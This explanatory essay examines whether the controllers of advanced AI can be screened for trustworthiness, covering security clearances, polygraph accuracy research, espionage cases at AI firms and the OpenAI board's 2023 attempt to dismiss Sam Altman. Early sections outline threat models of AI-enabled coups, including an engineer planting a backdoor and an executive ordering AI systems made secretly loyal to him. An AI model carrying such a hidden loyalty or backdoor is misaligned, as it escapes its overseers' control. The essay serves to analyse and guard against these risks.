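# Can the people who control powerful technology be screened for trustworthiness? Lie detectors, oaths of office and their limits

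## What would it mean to vet the people who control a powerful technology?

Vetting means examining a person's honesty, loyalty and character before deciding whether to trust them with a position. Governments vet officials who will handle secrets, and police departments vet recruits. The usual methods are interviews, record checks and inquiries among people who know the candidate. Some agencies add a polygraph, an instrument that records breathing, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers questions. In personnel security, the field that deals with the danger from insiders, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) classes vetting as a "pre-trust measure", one the employer applies before granting access. Supervision and monitoring come afterwards, so the employer can usually correct a vetting mistake by noticing the misconduct and dismissing the person.

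People who study advanced AI worry about a case in which nobody could correct the mistake of trusting the wrong people. They have in mind AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. The first group to control such systems might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes using that advantage to stop all rival AI programs by force. The same power would let whoever controls the system overturn political and military authority at home in a "snap coup". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global power.

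Such power might also last. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI systems could take over that work. A ruler would then no longer depend on supporters and might stay in office indefinitely. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann imagined a Hitler or a Stalin with an obedient AI and technology that kept him from dying.

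All of this is a forecast, and Forethought said the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive. In a milder form of the problem, a leader is very hard to remove for some years. In either form, elections, courts and dismissal come too late or do not work, so people look for a test they could apply beforehand.

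### Who the controllers would be

A controller is a person who can direct a powerful technology or decide who may use it. For advanced AI, Forethought expects the greatest risk to come from the leaders of the foremost AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A head of state could gain power by insisting that military robots put his orders above the law. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would know. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally before release, describes a simpler scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and eventually begin to use it for their own ends.

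Senior technical staff also belong on the list, because an engineer with full access could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system later. But engineers have superiors who can check their work and revoke their access, and institutions already know how to vet people in that position. The American debate of 2026 was largely about technical staff. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), for example, argues for a clear framework for vetting foreign employees of AI laboratories.

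Vetting chief executives or heads of state differs from screening employees, partly because there are so few leaders to judge. An agency that tests thousands of people can turn away some honest ones and hire others, and it can study its mistakes. Vetting five or ten people yields hardly any mistakes to learn from, and a single mistake may cause the catastrophe the vetting was meant to prevent.

People who control a powerful technology can influence their own vetting. Whoever vets a chief executive may owe their job to that executive, or hope for a favour from the company. Althaus and Baumann considered asking a candidate's past associates for their judgement, but noted that a manipulative person could have charmed those associates or could bribe them to lie. They added that many people suspected early on what Hitler, Stalin and Mao were like, but that anyone who said so risked serious reprisals.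 A government can also misuse vetting against its opponents, by using a supposed test of character to brand them as psychopaths.

The people who control a powerful technology are also hard to remove. OpenAI's founders set the company up as a nonprofit whose board had a duty to put the safety of humanity before the company's success, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. In November 2023 that board suddenly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back within days. WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* centres on this episode. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, it had the formal authority to dismiss him and could not make the dismissal last. The New Yorker's reporters later spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him to ask whether he can be trusted. Their inquiry resembled the background investigation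 for a security clearance, except that it came years after he took the job and the reporters had no power to deny him the position.

Althaus and Baumann argued for screening leaders by drawing a comparison with security clearances. An applicant for a top-secret clearance in the United States accepts interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, a review of psychiatric records and sometimes a polygraph. This would be an outrageous intrusion for a routine job, but people tolerate it because of what is at stake. Yet most elected and appointed positions in government require no personality test, although their holders can do far more damage than a clerk with a secret file. This is a good argument that intrusive vetting of controllers would be justified if it worked. Althaus and Baumann were themselves doubtful that it does. They thought that clever people with malevolent traits can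 easily fool the existing questionnaires and interviews, and they wanted research into measures that nobody can game.

### A proposal to scan AGI researchers

A writer on an online discussion forum suggested a more direct solution, which was to use brain scans as lie detectors on researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The short post says that a company called No Lie MRI claims an accuracy of 99 percent or more. The writer conceded that the true figure might be lower, but argued that the scans would still add a layer of security, since anyone who seemed suspicious could be investigated further. Researchers would be asked whether they were spies and what they understood by respect for democratic values. The writer also suggested asking, "Would you respect democratic values if AGI gave you great power?"

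The accuracy claim needs its own evidence. A researcher whose study No Lie MRI had helped to fund told the World Economic Forum (2016) that it was still unclear whether brain scans would ever become a forensic tool. Even a scanner that detected every lie would help with some of the questions far more than others, because they are about very different things.

### Past facts, present intentions and future conduct

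"Are you a spy?" is mostly a question about past facts, since the researcher either had or had not agreed to work for a foreign service before the scan. Other evidence may exist, such as payments, messages and meetings. Investigators can look for it if the scan looks suspicious, so the writer's fallback of taking a closer look makes sense here.

When we ask researchers what they plan to do with the access they are about to receive, we are asking about a present intention. For half a century, psychologists studied lies about past events almost exclusively, as *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* recounts. The attacks of September 11, 2001 did much to change that, because detecting a lie about a plan might prevent a crime. In this research, a false intention is a future action that a person claims they will perform but does not mean to. The typical case is a cover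 story, such as when a traveller describes a holiday but has come to do something else.

Intentions are probably harder to test than past facts. A truthful person describing last week can draw on memories that a liar lacks, but has only a plan to draw on when describing next week, and people imagine future events in less detail than they remember past ones. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* therefore allows that cues to a false intention may be fainter than cues to a false account of the past. Still, people can lie about what they currently intend, so a lie detector could in principle catch an engineer who has already decided to plant a backdoor and denies it.

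For most people, saying how they would use great power is a prediction about their own conduct rather than a statement of intention. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* distinguishes an intention from a mere desire by three features: it concerns only the person's own actions, it comes with strong commitment, and it involves some planning. A researcher who hopes to behave well if AGI ever makes them powerful meets the first condition. They may feel some commitment, though nothing has tested it. No one has ever been in that situation, and they almost certainly have no plan for it, because they do not know what the power would consist of, who would oppose them or what they would lose by giving it up.

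People can sincerely say how they would use power and be wrong. *Detecting false intent using eye blink measures* uses the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of deception, which is a deliberate attempt to make someone else believe what the deceiver considers untrue. By that definition, a researcher who says "yes, I would respect democratic values" and believes it has deceived nobody, even if they rule by decree ten years later. A perfect lie detector would correctly pass them, because they were not lying when tested. Investigators also could not learn from bank records or intercepted messages what someone will do with power they do not yet have.

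Lie detection therefore covers, at most, past facts and present intentions. Predicting future conduct from these requires separate evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by a committee of the US National Academies, raised this difficulty about tests on job applicants. Even if a polygraph showed that an applicant had used illegal drugs, or had lied about it during the test, it would not show whether that made the applicant more likely to spy. Establishing that would require a record of what became of people who had used drugs or lied about it. Measures of malevolent traits are meant to predict future conduct, and an oath of office is meant to influence it.

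Vetting would help a good deal if it removed the people who already want to seize power, who are presumably the most dangerous. But it could miss people who form that intention later. Forethought points out that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once a clear opportunity appears, which could be after they have been tested. *I'm Sorry Dave* similarly describes insider risk as changing over time, sometimes rapidly.

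### Screening and its error rates

The forum proposal is an example of screening, which means testing people to decide whether to trust them with a position, when no particular misdeed is under investigation. Screening differs from investigating a known event, even when both use the same instrument.

A case from October 2026 shows the contrast. US authorities announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. His lawyer called the allegations wholly out of character and, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, noted that he was charged only with unlawful recording and was not accused of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. Whatever a court decides, the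 investigators had a specific object, room and period of time to ask about. They could ask a suspect "Did you put the recorder there?", and both sides would understand what would count as a truthful answer.

An examiner investigating a known event can test a suspect without asking about guilt. In a concealed information test, the examiner offers several possible details of the crime, only one of them correct, and watches for the strongest bodily reaction. After a burglary, the choices might be the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window and the balcony. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary should have no reason to react more to the true point of entry than to the others. The National Research Council explained that typical security screening cannot use this method because the examiner must know the details of a specific event, and screening does not investigate one.

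That leaves general questions, such as whether an employee ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee may not know the answer, because it may be unclear whether a vague remark to a spouse counts. People can believe they are lying when what they say is true, or the reverse. The committee found no clear and stable agreement on how to judge answers to such questions in any agency that used them. Answers to a question about "respecting democratic values" would be much harder to judge, because sincere democrats disagree about what those values require.

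Three numbers describe how a screening test performs, and the luggage scanner at an airport illustrates all of them.

- The **base rate** is the share of the people tested who really are untrustworthy. If 10 of every 1,000 suitcases contain a knife, the base rate of knives is 1 percent.
- The **sensitivity** is the share of untrustworthy people whom the test flags. If the scanner picks out 9 of those 10 suitcases, its sensitivity is 90 percent.
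- The **false-positive rate** is the share of trustworthy people whom the test wrongly flags. If the scanner also stops 99 of the 990 harmless suitcases, its false-positive rate is 10 percent.

The last two numbers trade off against each other. An operator who stops every bag with an odd shape in it will find more knives but also delay more innocent travellers. A single figure for "accuracy", like the 99 percent in the forum post, combines the two. When the base rate is low, that figure can be very high even if the test misses most of the people it is supposed to find.

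Measuring sensitivity also requires an independent way to know who was untrustworthy. Airport staff can check a scanner's result by opening the suitcase. Examiners asking about past facts can sometimes use a confession or documents, though these are often missing or disputed. There are no checked cases of how someone will behave with unprecedented power over everyone else, so nobody can say what share of future tyrants a test would catch. A company that quotes such a figure has measured something else, most likely how well its test identifies people who were told to lie in a laboratory.

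## How are the people who run AI projects vetted today?

American AI companies largely decide for themselves whom to vet and how. The government vets their staff mainly when someone needs a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information, and most work on advanced AI is not classified. But people who want stricter vetting in AI laboratories often propose modeling it on the clearance process.

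### What a security clearance examines

The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017, set out the criteria for security clearances under thirteen headings. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance rules for the whole executive branch. Three of the headings deal with allegiance to the United States and ties to other countries. The rest cover finances, criminal conduct, personal conduct, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour, psychological conditions, outside activities, the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems.

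Much of this is a search for weaknesses that someone else could exploit, such as large debts. A relative abroad does not automatically disqualify an applicant, but the adjudicator, the official who decides the case, considers which country the relative is in, how close the relationship is and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. Hiding the relationship can itself be disqualifying.

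Adjudicators are supposed to judge the "whole person" rather than add up points, by asking how serious past conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again. If doubt remains, they must resolve it in favour of national security, so the government knowingly turns away some trustworthy people to catch more untrustworthy ones.

Some agencies also use a polygraph, but the guidelines forbid an agency to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts. The agency must also have other significant information, such as an admission. The guidelines acknowledge how little anyone can test directly: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator mostly infers from past facts how reliable the person will be.

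### Before and after access

*I'm Sorry Dave* distinguishes pre-trust measures, such as the clearance investigation, from "in-trust" measures, which an organisation applies to people who already have access. These include confidential channels for reporting a colleague who is behaving oddly, software that detects unusual activity on a computer account, and tools that stop files from leaving the network. Both kinds depend on what the paper calls foundations, such as governance and workplace culture.

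In-trust measures matter because most known insiders turned after they were hired. According to the paper, spies who join an organisation with hostile plans already in mind are less common, though the best insiders may never be found and the evidence on the whole subject is flimsy. The US government therefore keeps checking people after it has cleared them. The *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists one directive on what clearance holders must report about themselves and another on continuous evaluation, which means checking their records between full investigations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported an official's claim that AI had cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours.

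A case from Google shows why the timing of vetting matters. A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets about AI for the benefit of China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google hired him in 2019. According to the original indictment, described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he began taking files three years later, while secretly starting to work for two Chinese companies. If those dates are right, a background check in 2019 could not have found the theft because it hadn't happened yet.

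Monitoring did not work very well either. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year, first pasting their contents into a note-taking application and converting the notes to PDFs to avoid being noticed. Google confronted him in December 2023 after learning of some uploads. He allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at the office door that week to make it seem he was at work.

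### What AI companies do, and what others want them to do

A private laboratory has fewer ways to vet people than a government. It can check identity, criminal records and past employment, and monitor its own computers, but it has no access to intelligence files. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from giving job applicants a lie-detector test. Employment law also limits when a company can reject people because of their national origin, so screening for foreign ties, as the government clearance system does, is legally risky.

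Within those limits the companies have become stricter. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff, restricted who could discuss sensitive projects and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors. In June 2024 OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone to its board, presenting him as an expert on cybersecurity. He is a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that conducts electronic spying and protects government networks. People with that background know how to protect secrets from foreign intelligence services, but that is a different skill from judging whether their own chief executive can be trusted with power.

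Proposals made in 2026 would involve the government in vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society. Its agenda includes "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", on the grounds that AI laboratories face attacks by states that no company can fend off alone. Vetting is not listed separately among the ten areas participants ranked most important, although partnerships between government and laboratories came sixth.

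President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security on June 5, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, improving the security of data centres and helping to vet personnel. The agencies must develop the partnerships, but vetting is optional for both them and the companies. The memorandum doesn't set vetting criteria or specify which staff would be covered.

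Laboratories could not simply adopt the existing clearance, because it is generally open only to American citizens and many leading AI researchers are foreigners. The government would also be an interested party. The same memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Officials who helped decide who may work at a laboratory could use that power to pressure it in such a dispute. The government's help would still be useful, since only a government can say whether an applicant's name appears in its counterintelligence files. But the risk of pressure is a reason to have the government supply information and let somebody else make the decision.

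### The recorder in the conference room

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, made these proposals look more urgent. He is accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room where executives met each other and briefed government officials. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, and OpenAI hired him in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

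OpenAI's security staff found the device on September 30, 2026, according to the criminal complaint as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The thumb-sized recorder, a model that sells for $24, was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The complaint says that somebody had used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build and hide such a recorder. There is no footage of anyone installing the device, but a camera the company later put in the room allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on October 5. Staff found a second, similar device that day in a bag he had left unattended, according to the National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

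Federal authorities arrested him on October 9. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, which his lawyer said he had booked beforehand. The charge, illegally intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors later made more serious accusations without changing the charge. On November 23 they said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer had argued in a November 20 filing that he had no special or covert ties to that government and had given investigators access to his phone. Both accounts appear in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). A judge released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, citing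 insufficient evidence that he had been spying for Saudi Arabia, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On November 25 prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing on that request was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

A clearance investigation would certainly have looked at his foreign ties, some of which were public, but it might not have kept him out. He was listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh, and he had said on a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia eventually. He also had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had spent five years at Meta. Plenty of honest engineers invest in their home country and hope to move back, so a rule strict enough to exclude him on those facts would exclude a great many others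 without showing that any of them was a spy. In-trust measures exposed the recorder, first a search of the room and then an examination of digital records and camera footage.

### What this vetting does not ask

If a laboratory adopted all of these measures and they worked perfectly, it would be much better protected against spies and thieves, but it would still know very little about whether its leaders would abuse their power.

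The clearance system leaves out many of the most powerful people. The Security Executive Agent's rules do not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress or Supreme Court justices. Voters or their representatives choose these people, and it would be dangerous to let an agency overrule that choice. Company chief executives fall under the rules only if they need classified information or hold a sensitive position.

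The criteria would also be a poor fit. The guideline on allegiance comes closest to addressing seizures of power. It lists as a concern support for people who use unconstitutional means to overthrow the government or to prevent others from exercising their rights. That could exclude a member of a violent movement, but not an executive who has never belonged to one and who first considers taking power when his company's AI makes it possible. He may also have no debts or foreign handler, and he would not need to steal the system because he already directs it.

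A company's board of directors is supposed to judge its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to do so in 2023.

### The board's case against Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its ability to do its job, but gave no examples. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said Altman would return under a mostly new board.

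Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, explained why in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not supervise Altman because they depended on him for the facts.

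OpenAI's new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The reviewers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also faulted the old board for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board and said that he should have handled his dispute with one former director with more grace.

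This review is probably the most thorough formal examination any head of an AI company has undergone, but it settled less than one might hope. The two directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. The review also covered only why the old board had acted and whether it had to, a narrower question than whether Altman could be trusted with an AI system powerful enough to overturn a government.

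More evidence came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memorandum for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also acknowledged that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. A clearance investigator would have interviewed the people concerned separately, but the directors had no investigators and thought they could not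 ask around without alerting Altman.

### What the founders feared in 2017

Musk claims in his lawsuit that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated money to support. OpenAI denies this and says that Musk wanted control for himself and is now trying to hurt a competitor. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the case should go to a jury. The dispute is about promises made to a charity and its donors, so a court can decide it without finding out how either man would behave with AGI.

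The founders' emails, which became public through the case, address that question more directly. In September 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk had written that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the proposed arrangement still gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He said he did not want such control, they wrote, but the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

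In the same email, they told Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and added that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

The emails are weak evidence about the character of Musk or Altman, because they come from a negotiation over who would run OpenAI, in which every participant had something to gain, and because the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to present. But Sutskever and Brockman had worked with both men for nearly two years and still could not tell what either wanted. They asked Musk for a structure in which nobody would have to rely on his good intentions, rather than for better proof of them.

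## How well does the polygraph work?

Sutskever and Brockman could judge what Musk and Altman wanted only from conversations and emails. Government agencies with doubts about an employee often turn to the polygraph. It helps examiners tell liars from truth-tellers when they ask about a particular event, though researchers disagree about how much. The evidence that it works for screening is much weaker, and its defenders often value it more for what people admit during the session than for the readings.

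### What happens in an examination

An examination starts with a pre-test interview. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, the examiner builds rapport and gathers information, which is used to word the questions. The examiner then attaches the sensors. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003) describes rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen that record breathing, two small metal plates on the fingers that record sweating, and a cuff that records blood pressure. A short trial usually follows, in which the person lies on purpose so that the examiner can see whether their body produces readable reactions.

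Most examiners then use the comparison question test, which mixes two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Comparison questions, such as "Have you ever broken a rule at work?", concern vaguer misdeeds that almost everyone has committed. To get the person to deny these too, the examiner suggests beforehand that anyone who admits to them looks like the kind of person who would take the file. In another version, the examiner tells the person to lie in reply to the comparison questions.

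An innocent person is supposed to react more strongly to the comparison questions, because they are lying in their answers or at least feel unsure about them. A guilty person lies in reply to both kinds, but the question about the file is the bigger threat and should provoke the bigger reaction. According to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), there are usually three questions of each kind. The examiner scores the differences between the reactions, and the total determines whether the result is truthful, deceptive or inconclusive.

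If the person seems to have failed, the examiner uses a post-test interview to try to get an admission or confession. Researchers therefore distinguish the polygraph test, meaning the questions and readings, from the polygraph examination, which also includes the interrogation.

Screening follows much the same procedure with broader questions. When the US Energy Department screened people with access to sensitive nuclear programmes, its examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information systems.

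The examiner has a lot of influence over the result. In *The Polygraph*, a recent podcast debate from the British security research centre CREST, Aldert Vrij said that examiners who believe a suspect is guilty tend to stress the relevant questions, which makes the suspect more likely to fail. Those who believe the suspect is innocent tend to stress the comparison questions instead. This would matter a great deal in vetting a famous chief executive, because every examiner would already have an opinion of him.

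### No bodily response is specific to lying

The main weakness of the polygraph is that no known bodily response occurs only when people lie. A person may sweat from fear of being caught in a lie or from fear of being falsely accused. The National Research Council committee reported some evidence that truthful people react like liars when others already believe they are guilty, or when they belong to a group that society looks down on. Examiners try to get around this problem by asking comparison questions, which let them measure each person against themselves. This works only if an honest person finds the comparison question more troubling than an accusation of spying.

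Defenders of the polygraph accept part of this. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph testing for sex offenders in Britain, told the CREST audience that the polygraph is not a lie detector and that there is no "lie response" to measure. He thinks the readings reflect mental effort and memory, and that people react more strongly to something they personally experienced than to a mere accusation. Vrij replied that no solid theory yet explains why the comparison question test works. The committee had also called its theoretical basis weak.

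Without such a theory, it is hard to know whether results from one group of people apply to another. Honts and colleagues gathered 138 sets of data on the test. Of these, 53 came from suspects, prisoners and others in the criminal justice system, 36 from members of the public, 31 from students and only 16 from people tested in connection with their work. Anyone who used the polygraph on the heads of AI companies would have to assume that they react like criminal suspects and students.

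### Testing for knowledge of a crime

The concealed information test is unsuitable for routine screening, but it avoids much of this difficulty when investigators know the details of a crime. The examiner checks whether a person recognizes the true detail among false ones. With six options per question, an innocent person has a one in six chance of reacting most to the correct answer by accident, and a one in 36 chance, or about 3 percent, of doing so on two questions. An examiner can therefore protect innocent people by adding questions, as long as those people do not know the answers.

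Vrij considers this the best polygraph test available, but Honts and colleagues point out that nobody has established its accuracy in real investigations, where the existing data suggest that it misses many guilty people. One possible reason is that a culprit may not remember the details the examiner has chosen. Japan is the only country whose police use it widely. They give about 5,000 tests a year, which would amount to about 0.6 percent of the crimes they investigated in 2018.

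The test also depends on keeping the details secret. Investigators at OpenAI could have asked suspects where in the conference room somebody had hidden the recorder. Once newspapers had reported that it was behind the television, innocent employees who had read the reports would recognise the answer too.

### What the 2003 review found

Congress and the Energy Department wanted to know whether the polygraph was good enough to screen staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council committee found 57 studies it could use to measure the polygraph's accuracy. All tested people about specific incidents, and most were laboratory experiments in which volunteers committed a mock crime and then denied it. The committee judged most of the relevant research too weak to have won funding from the main US science agencies.

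The committee nevertheless concluded that, among people not trained to beat the test, tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". One measure it used runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect test, and supporters of the polygraph cite the committee's estimate as 0.89. Roughly, if you picked one liar and one truth-teller at random, the liar would have the more suspicious readings 89 times out of 100. This does not mean that 89 percent of examiners' verdicts are right, because examiners see one person at a time and have to decide how suspicious the readings must be to judge that person a liar.

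The committee also thought the test was less accurate than the research suggested. Laboratory volunteers have little to lose, and their sessions vary less than real ones. The committee found no good evidence for practitioners' argument that real suspects are easier to read because they are more frightened. In studies of real cases, the examiner often knew the other evidence against the suspect, and the researchers often had no independent way to establish the truth.

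The evidence on screening was much weaker still. The committee found only one field study of job applicants, which was flawed and suggested lower accuracy. Four of the laboratory studies imitated screening, including one of the Energy Department's own test for spies and saboteurs, and they found about the same accuracy as the other laboratory studies. But the people who lied in them were lying about a specific, recent misdeed, so their position was much like that of a suspect in an investigation.

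The National Research Council committee expected real screening to be less accurate, partly because two employees who had committed the same minor breach of the rules might react quite differently to a general question. It also found that agencies did not keep records in a form that would let researchers check how accurate their screening was.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. One problem was that, because spies are so rare, a test sensitive enough to catch most of them would also implicate hundreds of loyal people for each spy it caught. The committee also found essentially no evidence on whether a polygraph adds anything to what an agency can learn by other means, which is what an agency that already interviews former colleagues and checks bank records needs to know.

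### How confessions can inflate accuracy

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, has long claimed much higher accuracy. In 2003 it cited 80 research projects with accuracy results between 80 and 98 percent, according to Cumming. It also argued that screening should be about as accurate as other polygraph testing, because both use the same instrument and rely on the same psychology. In 2011 a committee of the association reviewed the evidence in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, and put accuracy at 89 percent for tests about a specific event and 85 percent for tests covering several issues.

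The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar dispute such claims. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), they reviewed the research published since the committee's report and concluded that the quality of the research had hardly changed. They think the committee's findings still stand: the test does better than chance, but nobody knows its error rate. They also accuse supporters of misrepresenting the report as evidence of high accuracy.

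Much of the disagreement is about studies of real criminal cases. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who was guilty, and they usually find out from confessions. In 1991, Iacono used 800 imaginary crimes to show how this can go wrong. Each crime has two suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and the police use a polygraph that is no more accurate than a coin toss. They test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases, and they test the second suspect only if the first one passes. Of the guilty suspects who fail, a fifth confess when interrogated, and no one else confesses.

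In 400 cases the police test the guilty suspect first. 200 of these suspects fail, and 40 of those who fail confess. In the other 400 cases the police test the innocent suspect first, and 200 of these suspects pass. The police then test the guilty suspect in those 200 cases. 100 of them fail, and 20 of those who fail confess. Each of these 20 confessions also clears the innocent suspect who had already passed.

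A researcher who collects only the cases with a confession will have 60 guilty people, all of whom failed, and 20 innocent people, all of whom passed. The polygraph appears to be right every time, although it was no more accurate than a coin toss. The researcher never sees its mistakes, because the police don't interrogate a guilty person who passes, and an innocent person who fails has nothing to confess.

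Charles Honts and Steven Thurber replied in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019) that real investigations look nothing like this. They argued that police often test every suspect, that guilty people confess for reasons unrelated to a polygraph, and that innocent people sometimes confess falsely. Honts had also compared cases confirmed by a confession with cases confirmed by other evidence and found no difference in accuracy.

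That comparison is the best part of their reply because it tests the suspected bias directly. It isn't decisive, because a failed polygraph can lead detectives to look harder for other evidence against the same person, which makes those cases easier to confirm too. But if the bias were as strong as in Iacono's example, we would expect to see some difference.

Honts and Thurber also cite a review of 215 people who were wrongly convicted and later exonerated in cases that involved a polygraph. Before trial, 23 of these innocent people had failed a test and 44 had passed one. Honts and Thurber take this as evidence that the polygraph is better than a coin toss. Yet on these figures about a third of the innocent people tested failed, which is a poor result. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because failing a polygraph could have contributed to some of the convictions. Iacono's argument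 holds even if the polygraph is better than a coin toss, because he needs only to show that a study based on confessions could give a high accuracy figure for a bad test, and his example shows that.

### Newer evidence

The meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues, which pools the results of earlier studies, is the most ambitious attempt to settle the matter. Its 138 sets of data cover more than 11,000 polygraph decisions, and over 40 percent of the sets appeared too late for the committee to consider. In a group of 11 studies with typical results, examiners were right in 86 percent of the cases in which they reached a decision. People who judge honesty without any instrument are right about 54 percent of the time, slightly better than guessing. One of the three authors worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology, and Honts has researched the test since 1980.

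The 86 percent leaves out inconclusive results, which were more common for innocent people (18 percent) than for guilty ones (10 percent). The authors deliberately excluded broad tests of job applicants, so the figure does not directly measure accuracy in screening. Almost all of the 50 field studies relied on confessions, which the authors call a weakness. They mention two studies that avoided confessions by testing people in pairs and estimating accuracy mathematically. Those studies gave similar results, but the method is disputed. *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Ben-Shakhar and Iacono, 2021) continues the argument with the method's inventor.

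*Lie Detection: What Works?*, a more recent review in a psychology journal, supports a middle position. Physiological methods do better than watching someone's face and gestures, but their accuracy is well below what a court would need to convict beyond a reasonable doubt. Figures of 85 or 90 percent seem to be optimistic estimates for a competent examiner asking about a particular crime.

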